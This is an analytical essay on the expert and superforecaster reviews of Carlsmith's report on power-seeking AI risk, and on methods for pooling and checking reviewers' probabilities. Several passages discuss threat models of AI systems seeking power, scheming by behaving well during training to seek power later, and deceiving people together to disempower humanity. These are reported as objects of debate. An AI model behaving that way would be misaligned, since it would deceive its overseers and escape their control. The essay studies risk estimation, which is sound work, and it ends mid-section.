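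The summary of David Thorstad's objections is milder than his numbers. He wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Someone undecided could make the same complaint, but Thorstad gave alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1%, which means he thought the premise almost certainly false. One reader of *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the post that collected the reviews, laughed at Thorstad's overall probability and told reviewers to practise calibration. Another replied that nothing is wrong in principle with very low probabilities, since anyone who spreads belief over millions of possibilities has to give most of them tiny ones.

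Some of the numbers are harder to interpret. The anonymous academic gave a probability far below 0.1% to the last premise, that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith suspected a misreading, and a second round could have settled whether it was one. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave 65% overall, although his figures for the six premises multiply to 44%. He explained the difference by saying he suspected that long chains of premises push totals down. Garfinkel left his total at the product of his figures, 0.4%, but later said that it surprised him and that he would have guessed a couple of percent.

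### What the written exchange uncovered

Carlsmith needed the reviewers' written answers to find out why their probabilities differed. Garfinkel gave premise 3 a probability of 15%, named it as the most important disagreement, and explained with an example. Suppose human feedback teaches an AI system to avoid violence and to avoid a door marked "FIRE EXIT". The training building has only one such door, so the system learns to avoid that door rather than fire exits in general. In a new building it walks through fire exits, which its makers did not want, but it still never hurts anyone. The system is misaligned without seeking power, and Garfinkel didn't see why such cases should be rare. He asked whether making a safe AI system is more like making a plane that is unlikely to crash, which takes work, or like making trousers that are unlikely to explode, which any sensible method achieves.

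Carlsmith conceded that the fire-exit example exposed something he needed to make clearer, and said that training systems specifically against power-seeking was one of his main sources of optimism. His remaining worry was that a system might behave well during training because it planned to seek power later. Training would then reward the scheming along with the good behaviour. He agreed that this was "a pretty specific kind of story", and said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen.

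Aschenbrenner reached the same point from premise 5. He argued that rival powers already keep dangerous agents in check, giving China and Amazon as examples, and that governments could bomb a rogue system's data centres. He thought humanity would lose only if many AI systems deceived people together for years, or if one system suddenly leapt far ahead of all the others. Carlsmith denied that his argument needed either. He pointed out that chimpanzees have lost control of their future to humans as a group, even though no single human rules the world and humans compete with each other. And if nobody knows how to build aligned APS systems, everyone who builds them will build misaligned ones, even if the systems don't conspire. He did agree that eliminating deception would be a huge help.

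Two reviewers objected to different premises, and both objections led Carlsmith back to deception as a possible crux. None of the six premises is about deception, so an organiser who looked only at the table would have missed it. A revised questionnaire could ask about it directly.

Kokotajlo and Carlsmith discussed timelines in the comments on the collected reviews. Kokotajlo had argued that anyone who was 80% sure that a trillion times more computing power would be enough for APS systems should be at least 40% sure that a million times more would be. Carlsmith had objected, reading this as a general rule for any starting probability. They resolved this when they compared figures, because Carlsmith was less than 80% sure about the trillion. Carlsmith put the probability of APS systems by 2030 at 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at 50%. Kokotajlo thought this difference was too small to affect decisions,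 but Carlsmith thought it could. They agreed that language models would keep improving as developers made them bigger, and that the open question was whether this would produce systems that plan and understand power.

Garfinkel and Carlsmith took longer to sort out what they each meant by "planning". Garfinkel counted a system as planning only if it could keep improving its decisions by thinking for longer, without new training. Carlsmith meant any system that models the effects of its actions and chooses on that basis. They wrote pages about this on the form and continued in the comments, where Carlsmith eventually labelled the two ideas "Joe-planning" and "Ben-planning". A facilitated discussion, as in IDEA, might have let them distinguish the two meanings in an afternoon.

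Thorstad still holds the objection behind his low probability. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for AI catastrophe needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence claim, and that none of the claim's leading defences establishes that version.

### Lifland's objection to the question

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, answered every question on the form but argued in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that its questions were the wrong ones. He wrote that the six premises make readers think about how a catastrophe might happen, when they should be thinking about what it would take to become safe. He compared this to a board game, where good players look for "win conditions", positions from which they are confident of winning. For AI, a win condition might be an agreement among the leading developers to slow down and use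 weaker, trustworthy systems to stop anyone else from building dangerous ones.

Lifland claimed that the framing affects the numbers people come up with, even though in theory it shouldn't, because the chance of catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it add up to 100%. A reviewer who imagines one company releasing one dangerous system may think it unlikely. But if fifty developers each independently have a 5% chance of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Carlsmith's fourth premise says "some" systems, so a careful reviewer would allow for this. Lifland suspected that most people would not do so fully, and that they would feel overconfident writing down 90% even where it was right. He gave the premise 90% himself, and 30% overall, or 35–40% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way.

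Carlsmith replied that asking about a good outcome was too broad, because AI could behave perfectly and the future could still go badly through human misuse or an unrelated disaster. He accepted that the report could say more about the need for a state in which nobody deploys a dangerous system. Lifland answered that one can ask which situations are stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe without asking which ones are ideal. That seems right, and it would have been easy to test by giving half the reviewers the premises in Carlsmith's wording and the other half a version about reaching safety. Carlsmith's appendix contained a version of his argument in positive terms, but he wrote that he was too used to the original premises for it to be much of a check on his own numbers.

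### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to cover the superforecasters' review and forecasts about AGI. The review's first round had 21 participants, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts. In September 2022, all 21 worked in isolation on a form almost identical to the earlier one, with an extra question about the "multiple stage fallacy", the error of reaching too low a probability by splitting a claim into many steps.

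Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform where the forecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers. Other superforecasters also joined in. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 for a last round of updates. The final figures are medians of everyone's latest forecasts.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
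|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

Superforecasters gave higher median probabilities than Carlsmith to each of the first three premises, which were that people would be able to build powerful AI systems, would want to, and would find them hard to align. Their final answer was only 1% because of what they expected to happen afterwards. They doubted that the systems would do a trillion dollars of damage, doubted much more strongly that this would grow into a permanent loss of human control, and gave less than even odds that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe.

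Individual answers varied widely around the medians. In the first round, two forecasters were 100% sure that alignment would be hard. One also gave a 100% chance that a trillion-dollar failure would follow, while the other gave 0.001%. Expertise in AI made little visible difference. The median total was 0.15% among the AI experts and 0.35% among the eight other forecasters who gave a usable number; a ninth wrote "20% or around 0%". One expert gave an overall probability of 5%, although their six answers multiply to less than 0.01%.

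It is unclear whether the discussion caused the rise from 0.3% to 1%, because new people joined between the rounds and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The medians for the last three premises also fell while the overall median rose. To isolate the effect of discussion, Good Judgment would have had to compare forecasts from the same 21 people just before and just after it.

The answers to the extra questions are a partial check. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause extinction or permanently curtail humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which is reasonably consistent with 1% for a narrower set of events over a shorter period. It is less clear why they gave 80% to APS systems by 2070 but only 40% to AGI. Presumably they thought a system could be dangerous in Carlsmith's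 sense long before it could do everything a person can.

### What Carlsmith changed

Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, before the superforecasters had started. He announced the change in notes to the abstract, the introduction and the section on probabilities, but gave no reason and did not mention the reviews. He also did not publish new figures for the premises, so readers cannot tell which of them he had become more worried about.

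The reviewers' numbers probably did not cause Carlsmith to raise his estimate. Lifland's and Levinstein's reviews joined the public collection only later, and seven of the other ten totals were below 5%, so moving towards the typical reviewer would have lowered his estimate. He may have found the more worried reviewers' arguments persuasive, or he may have been reacting to a year of progress in AI. One small clue is in the comments on the collected reviews, where Garfinkel suggested that the long chain of premises might have biased his own total downwards. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic to the idea and was thinking about how to address it. Such a bias would be a reason for anyone using the six premises to raise their estimate, but Carlsmith did not say that it was why he raised his.

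Carlsmith said more about the superforecasters. In October 2023 he wrote that he had moved "somewhat" towards them but not heavily, and gave three reasons. He didn't say how far "somewhat" was in numbers.

The superforecasters' written arguments had not moved Carlsmith much. Others have been harsher about superforecasters. A former employee of the forecasting site Metaculus reported asking them about AI risk and often finding almost no awareness of the main arguments and no interest in them. Another critic said that they relied mostly on the observation that new technologies have rarely threatened extinction, which is little help if AI is more like a new species than a new technology. When someone pointed readers to the published reviews, one person who looked at the material on high-impact failures called it "obviously crazy". A defender of superforecasters replied in the same discussion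 that these critics were using their own beliefs about AI to decide who argued well. Carlsmith had the same difficulty, and he was also judging objections to his own work. Anyone can read 17 of the 21 reviews, but the other four are private, and they include two of the five highest totals. It would be a better test to have people with no stake in the answer grade the arguments without seeing the reviewers' names or probabilities, but nobody seems to have tried this.

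His second reason was that he did not know how far to trust the numbers, since superforecasters have not proved themselves on questions about the distant future. Critics add that superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on standard tests. If so, that is a good reason to distrust their timelines, but their timelines were shorter than Carlsmith's. Their low overall estimate comes from the last three premises, and at least two of those are largely about how governments, companies and the public would respond to a crisis, which is closer to the political forecasting superforecasters are known for. Carlsmith has no long-range record either, so there seems to be little reason to give his number much more weight than theirs unless his arguments are better, which goes back to his first reason.

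The third was that he had already allowed for some disagreement, because he knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. The original report supports this, since he says in it that he tried to correct for having friends and colleagues who were mostly worried. He compared himself to the specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who also still disagreed with superforecasters after a long debate. Disagreement he expected is not new evidence, so the reasoning is sound, but its force depends on what he expected. If he had foreseen a median of 1%, he would have no reason to change his estimate, but if he had foreseen 3%, he would have some. Carlsmith does not appear to have written down a guess before the results came in, so nobody can check how much of the disagreement he had allowed for.

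## How should reviewers' probabilities be combined and checked?

Good Judgment summarised its superforecasters' answers with medians. Nobody published a summary figure for the twelve earlier reviewers of Carlsmith's report, so anyone who wants one has to choose a rule for pooling their probabilities into one. These reviewers disagreed so much that three common rules give 16.8%, 2.75% and 1.3% for the same twelve answers.

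### Three rules, three answers

Two reviewers gave limits instead of exact probabilities, so the sums below use 77% for Nate Soares's "above 77%" and 0.001% for the anonymous academic's "below 0.001%".

The **mean** adds the probabilities and divides by the number of reviewers, n:

pooled probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The twelve probabilities add up to 201.4 percentage points, and 201.4 / 12 = 16.8%.

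The **median** is the middle answer when the organiser lines them up from lowest to highest. With an even number of answers, it is halfway between the middle two, which here are 2% and 3.5%:

pooled probability = (2% + 3.5%) / 2 = 2.75%

The **geometric mean of odds** takes three steps. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The organiser turns each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root, then turns the result back into a probability:

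o = p / (1 − p)

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

For the twelve reviewers, O is 0.0129 and the pooled probability is 1.3%.

| Rule | All twelve | Without Thorstad | Without Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.8% | 18.3% | 11.3% |
| Median | 2.75% | 3.5% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 3.4% | 0.8% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest estimates. Soares and Kokotajlo account for 142 of the 201 percentage points, and if Thorstad had written 1% instead of 0.00002%, the mean would have risen by less than a tenth of a point. The same change would have more than doubled the geometric mean of odds, from 1.3% to 3.1%. The geometric mean is also sensitive to how we read the academic's "below 0.001%". If the academic meant one in ten million, it falls to 0.9%, and if they meant zero, it falls to zero regardless of the other eleven estimates.

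### When each rule makes sense

Taking the mean of the reviewers' probabilities is correct if one reviewer has the right picture of the world, the others add nothing to it, and nobody can tell which reviewer that is. Each reviewer's number then has an equal chance of being the right one. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean on this ground. It adds that the alternative, the geometric mean of odds, can give probabilities that don't add up to 100% when exactly one of several outcomes must happen. Suppose three experts are judging three such outcomes, and each gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, while the mean gives each a third.

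The essay also argues that because decisions depend on probabilities, whether one expert's true view of a serious event is 1% or 3% matters far more than whether another's is 0.01% or much lower. That seems right for a council deciding how much to spend on a dam. A one-in-twelve chance that Soares is right would alone put the risk above 6%.

A commenter on the essay replied with a lottery example. Nine people correctly say that a ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which is far too high. Another commenter reversed the example. Nine people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence, and they get one in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth says one in ten after looking up the sequence and finding it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. Both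 examples have the same ten probabilities, so the organiser has to read the reasons to decide which outlier to trust, and no formula based only on the probabilities can replace that.

The case for the geometric rule assumes instead that each reviewer holds part of the evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, consider two people who start with the same probabilities and then see different evidence. (For a yes-or-no question, their geometric pool is the same as the geometric mean of odds.) One person sees the first of two coin tosses land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Between them they know the result. If both give probabilities for all four possible sequences, the geometric pool puts 100% on heads followed by tails. The mean puts a third on that sequence and divides the rest between two others, each of which one person has already ruled out.

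Pettigrew and Weisberg do not think this settles much. Other formulas pass the same test, and a person who lists a probability for every sequence has in effect revealed what they saw, so asking them directly would be easier. The mean can also do better than the geometric rule when people report only one prediction. Suppose one person has seen 90 heads in 100 tosses of a bent coin and another has seen 50 in a different 100. Together they have seen 140 heads in 200 tosses, which suggests a probability of about 70% for heads on the next toss. The mean of their predictions, 90% and 50%, is also 70%, while the geometric rule gives 75%.

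The geometric rule also suits a panel that may have to revise its answers. Suppose a new incident ought to double every reviewer's odds. The geometric rule gives 2.5% whether the reviewers update before pooling or the organiser doubles the pooled odds afterwards. The order matters with the mean, because the twelve reviewers would average 22.2% if they updated first, but doubling the odds of the old 16.8% mean gives 28.7%.

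The geometric rule has mostly done best in tests on questions with known answers. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues compared pooling methods on 69 questions about world politics with 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric rule beat both the mean and the median. Another comparison, on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, used the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. The geometric rule scored 0.130, the median 0.134 and the mean 0.138. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved all three, to between 0.116 and 0.122, so the choice of weights mattered more than the choice of rule. Cooke's method would weight reviewers by how well they answer test questions, but Open Philanthropy did not give its reviewers any.

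These results carry over poorly to Carlsmith's reviewers. The Metaculus forecasts in that comparison all lay between 1% and 99%, so no one could lower the pooled estimate with an answer of one in five million. Raising the four lowest of the twelve answers to 1% increases the geometric rule's result from 1.3% to 6.1%.

The median requires the fewest assumptions. It doesn't depend on which numbers we substitute for "above 77%" or "below 0.001%", and a reviewer who misread the question can shift it only a little. For a panel like this one, it is probably the best single figure to report, as long as the organiser publishes every answer beside it. A decision-maker who cares about expected losses should also see the mean, since the median would be the same if Soares and Kokotajlo had both written 5%. The organiser should announce the rule for combining answers before the answers arrive, because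 the possible results span a thirteenfold range and someone who chooses the rule afterwards can choose the conclusion.

### Do the numbers fit together?

If reviewers give both premise probabilities and an overall probability, the organiser can check one against the other. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) points out that the superforecasters' final premise medians multiply to 0.21%, while their median for the overall probability was 1%. In the first round, when the forecasters worked alone, the difference was in the other direction, with premise medians that multiply to 0.89% and an overall median of 0.3%.

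Neither gap shows that anybody made a mistake, because medians need not multiply. Here three engineers judge the first two steps of the dam's collapse:

| | Storm | Jam, given storm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Second engineer | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Third engineer | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 16% |

Suppose three engineers each estimate the probabilities of two steps and multiply them to get a total. The first writes 20% and 80%, the second writes 80% and 20%, and the third writes 20% twice. The medians for the two steps multiply to 4%, but the median total is 16%. If the third engineer writes 80% twice instead, the step medians multiply to 64% and the median total is still 16%. The product of the step medians can be lower or higher than the median total, depending partly on whether people who give high probabilities for one step tend to give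 high or low ones for the other.

Means have the same problem. The geometric mean of the plain probabilities (not converted to odds) does multiply through, but the pooled probabilities of an event happening and not happening may not add up to 100%. If two reviewers give 10% and 90% for a catastrophe, the pooled probability is 30%. If the organiser had asked them about escaping it instead, the pooled probability would also be 30%, so the two would total only 60%.

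Checks for errors should therefore compare answers from the same person. One superforecaster gave premise probabilities that multiply to 0.4%, but an overall probability of 15%. The same person gave the last premise alone only 10%. If the 15% refers to all six premises coming true, this is impossible, because the probability of all six can't exceed the probability given for any one of them. The forecaster may have been including catastrophes that don't go through the six premises, in which case the 0.4% and 15% are estimates of different things. Another forecaster's premises multiply to 16%, but they gave an overall probability of 12%. Other routes to catastrophe can't explain this discrepancy, because they could only raise the overall probability.

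About a dozen of the 21 forecasters stated an overall probability very close to the product of their probabilities for the premises. Presumably most of them got it by multiplying, so the match doesn't show whether they would have given a similar number otherwise. To test that, organisers should ask for the overall probability before showing reviewers the premises, ask again at the end, and have reviewers explain any large difference.

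Carlsmith also noted that the superforecasters' last premise, whether a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, is largely an ethical question, so he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it. An organiser can therefore also report the product of the probabilities for the first five premises, which is about 0.5% using the final medians.

### Do long chains push estimates down?

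Garfinkel's answers pass the arithmetic check, but the 0.4% they imply was several times lower than the couple of percent he would have guessed. Small changes in his answers could produce a gap of that size. He gave the six premises probabilities of 30%, 80%, 15%, 50%, 30% and 75%. If he had given 40%, 90%, 25%, 65%, 45% and 85%, each at most 15 points higher, the product would have been 2.2%.

Critics of long arguments blame such results on the multiple-stage fallacy. Their standard example, from the online article *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning. If Silver's figures had really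 been conditional on passing the earlier stages, Trump's chance with two stages left should have been at most 25%.

According to the article, this method combines several errors. People forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages, and even those who remember don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes our minds less than experiencing it. Some stages also turn out to be optional, such as Silver's last one, a fight at the party convention that never happened. People also favour middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, concluded that nobody should use the method.

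Soares made the same complaint about Carlsmith's report. He wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that a three-step argument is at least better than a six-step one, because reviewers who lean towards 50% on each step will end up at 12.5% instead of 1.5%. He suspected that his own three-step estimate of 77% was too low for this reason. He also thought that later steps should get easier to believe, because someone whose first two predictions come true probably understood something, and the rest of their story deserves more trust.

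Carlsmith agreed with that last point but doubted how far it applies, because the difficulty of alignment has little to do with when powerful AI arrives. He also replied that some claims really are conjunctive, such as the claim that a person will win the lottery and be struck by lightning, and that estimating them as a whole can hide this. He wrote on the forum thread for the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that he would keep breaking claims into parts. He also estimated there that scenarios that bypass his premises make up no more than about half the risk. If he is right, leaving them out lowers the total by at most about a factor of two, which is far too little to explain the gap between Garfinkel and Soares.

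The forecaster who defended the method on the same thread said that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events in geopolitics, such as a border clash leading to war, and that going through the steps lowers their estimates. That forecaster had never used more than four steps, though. In *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, Van Gelder (2016) discusses a related error, which is failing to multiply the probabilities of independent events. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 35%, which is lower than most people would guess. He suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain the habit. In ordinary life, success at one stage is usually a sign of success at the next, so not multiplying may often serve people well.

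Soares's remedy was to break survival into steps as well. If a reviewer thinks humanity needs several pieces of luck to survive, multiplying their probabilities gives a low chance of survival too, and the reviewer then has to reconcile low estimates for both catastrophe and survival. Carlsmith found this helpful but pointed out that it isn't certain humanity needs every piece of luck on the list.

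Writing the argument as a list of alternatives can bias the estimate in the opposite direction, according to the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. Suppose a report names ten independent routes to disaster and the true chance of each is 1%, for a total of just under 10%. A reviewer who feels silly writing 1% and puts 5% for each route will get a total of about 40%.

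The reviews of Carlsmith's report offer only weak evidence on which bias is stronger. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether their product was above or below the estimate they would have given without multiplying. Among those whose stated total clearly differed from their product, more went above it than below, as did Kokotajlo. The fallacy would produce this pattern, but only a handful of people are involved, and some of them may have been adding probability for other routes. The possibility that a single reviewer has committed the fallacy is worth taking seriously when the reviewer, like Garfinkel, looks at the product and does not believe it.

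### The same arithmetic in safety arguments

Companies often have to argue the other side, that a catastrophe will not happen. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, took a small fragment of one, arguing that an AI model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. The fragment has seven components, and the conclusion needs all of them. If c is the confidence in each component and the components are independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires:

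c⁷ = 0.95, so c = 0.95^(1/7) = 0.993

To be 95% sure of a conclusion that depends on seven components, an assessor has to be 99.3% sure of each one. Being 95% sure of each would make them only about 70% sure of the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could honestly reach 99.3% on components that involve predictions, and a full safety case has many more than seven components.

A reviewer whose bias towards middling numbers stops them from giving probabilities above 90% will therefore understate the risk in a long threat-model report and overstate it in a long safety case. Someone comparing the two could easily conclude that neither the danger nor the safety is well supported.

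Barrett and colleagues caution that their result depends on the structure they tested, and that several different arguments for the same claim might do better. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 1%. Developers who want high confidence would therefore do better to find a second independent argument than to strengthen each step of the first. In a threat model, by contrast, a second independent route to catastrophe increases the risk.

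### Why the twelfth reviewer adds so little

If reviewers' errors were independent, averaging would cancel most of them. But the reviewers read the same report, many know the same people, and all may overlook the same route to disaster. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two reviewers' errors, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Assume that every reviewer is equally noisy. The variance of an average is a measure of how far it typically strays, and for n reviewers it falls to this fraction of one reviewer's variance:

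ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

Averaging shrinks only the second term. With ρ at 0.5:

- n = 4: 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625
- n = 12: 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54

If the correlation between reviewers' errors (ρ) is 0.5, averaging four reviewers' probabilities removes 37.5% of the variance of a single reviewer's error. Eight more reviewers remove only another 8% of that variance, and no number of reviewers can bring the remainder below 50%. Twelve reviewers with independent errors would bring it down to 8%. With ρ at 0.5, twelve reviewers are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

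An organiser therefore gains more from choosing different kinds of reviewers than from choosing more of them. Four reviewers with ρ at 0.2 give a fraction of 0.4, which is lower than any number of reviewers can reach with ρ at 0.5. Hiding the author's figures from reviewers should also lower ρ, since everyone who anchors on Carlsmith's 80% makes the same error if 80% is wrong.

Nobody knows ρ for Carlsmith's reviewers, and it can't be estimated from the spread of their answers, because an error they all share doesn't make their answers differ. Reviewers who agree closely may be accurate, or they may have taken their beliefs from the same source.

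Correlation also affects whether the pooled probability should be more extreme than any reviewer's own. Suppose two experts start at 50%, find independent evidence against a claim, and each end at 25%. Someone who has both pieces of evidence should go down to 10%. Some forecasters imitate this by "extremizing", which means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. Satopää and colleagues found that it helped, but it made no improvement on the Metaculus questions. It would be a poor idea for rare catastrophes. If the two experts had started at 10% and each found independent evidence that moved them up to 25%, the right combined answer would be 50%. Extremizing would put the pooled answer below 25%, because the formula treats 50% as everyone's starting point.

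### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

A shared error can also be in the report that everyone is reviewing. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind the calculation is sound. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument:

P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

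Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of the disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken, which a more precise calculation would not reduce.

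One in a thousand is a low estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a model of medical publishing in which between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious flaws must be more common than that, since many never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them.

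Their main example is a calculation made before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States. Physicists calculated that the chance of it producing a particle that would destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The calculation took around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The safety argument did have a gap. It relied on the Earth and Moon having survived similar natural collisions, but observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so survival alone is weaker evidence than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original.

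Later physicists offered even smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole made at the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. If the reader's two figures stay at one in a thousand each, the total is still about one in a million, whether the calculation gives 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁴⁰.

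Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument should raise a risk estimate that is already close to zero. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, but nearly every alternative to such an estimate is higher. Doubt should lower an estimate close to 100% for the same reason. They agree that this doubt can't reach zero, but a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses reduces it, and the black-hole analysis used three arguments in sequence. They also apply the test to their own paper and find that even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong, the report's one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

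"Probing the Improbable" suggests estimating P(A), the probability that an argument is sound, by asking separately whether the background theory holds, whether the model built on it fits the case, and whether the calculations are correct. In a review of Carlsmith's report, the theory would be the general picture of AI systems as planners with goals, the model would be the six premises, and the calculation would be the multiplication of their probabilities. Reviewers can easily overlook whether the model fits. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a fisherman.

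The formula matters most for very small estimates. If there is a 10% chance that Carlsmith's argument is unsound, and the risk in that case is 15%, his estimate rises only from 5% to 6%. If there is just a 1% chance that Thorstad is wrong, and the risk in that case is Carlsmith's 5%, Thorstad's estimate rises from 0.00002% to 0.05%, a roughly 2,500-fold increase.

Allowing for bad reasoning also changes the pooled figures. Suppose each of the twelve reviewers has a 5% chance of having reasoned badly, and the risk in that case is 10%. The mean falls only slightly, from 16.8% to 16.4%, and the median rises from 2.75% to 3.1%. The geometric mean of odds rises much more, from 1.3% to about 5.5%, because no reviewer's probability is now below 0.5%. The dispute over pooling rules is therefore partly about whether to believe the very small probabilities.

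An organiser should not make this correction for the reviewers, though. A personal probability is supposed to include the person's doubts about their own reasoning, and some reviewers will have allowed for those doubts while others just multiplied six figures. The form could instead ask how likely the reviewer thinks it is that the six-premise framing is badly wrong, and what the risk would be if it were. Thorstad's answers would show whether one in five million was really his overall probability.

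## Do reviewers' forecasts change anyone's conclusions?

Carlsmith said that the superforecasters' review had moved him "somewhat", but did not say how far. The Forecasting Research Institute has measured such changes in larger studies by recording people's probabilities before and after they argued with people who disagreed. Those participants were not reviewing a threat-model report, so the studies are only loosely comparable. A forecast may also change without affecting the report's conclusion or any decision based on it.

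### The persuasion tournament

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who worked on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics or existential risk in general. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. It had four stages:

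1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in all. They voted on which teammates had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. Paying for accuracy about the year 2100 is impractical, so for questions beyond 2030 the organisers used "reciprocal scoring". Each person predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored better the closer the prediction was.

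The median forecasts for AI were:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, first private forecast | 0.5% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2100, final forecast | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, final forecast | 2.13% | 12% |

"Catastrophe" here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. "Extinction" includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

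The gap on extinction shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 because the experts' forecast fell further than the superforecasters', which also fell, moving away from the experts' view. The experts began at 12 times the superforecasters' figure and ended at about eight times. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts' fall might reflect persuasion or the news at the time, and he did not want to put much weight on it. Dropouts could also have contributed. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the likeliest to leave, the median could fall without anyone changing their mind. The institute itself reported that few minds changed, even among the most active participants.

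Some participants blamed the format. One commented under the announcement that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning, and that their team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another kept wanting to set up calls. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) quotes his account of his main success, with someone who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and they began to think the problem might be solvable. He suspected that this person had several more objections like it, which the two of them never reached.

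Karger watched some exchanges stall after an expert cited the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. In other exchanges, someone admitted to having forgotten a key fact and changed their forecast.

Changing a forecast does not always improve it. The experts' forecasts for the cost of the largest AI training run started well above the superforecasters' and came down after discussion. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, but a leak in 2023 suggested that OpenAI had already spent $63 million on training GPT-4.

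### Eight weeks with the other side

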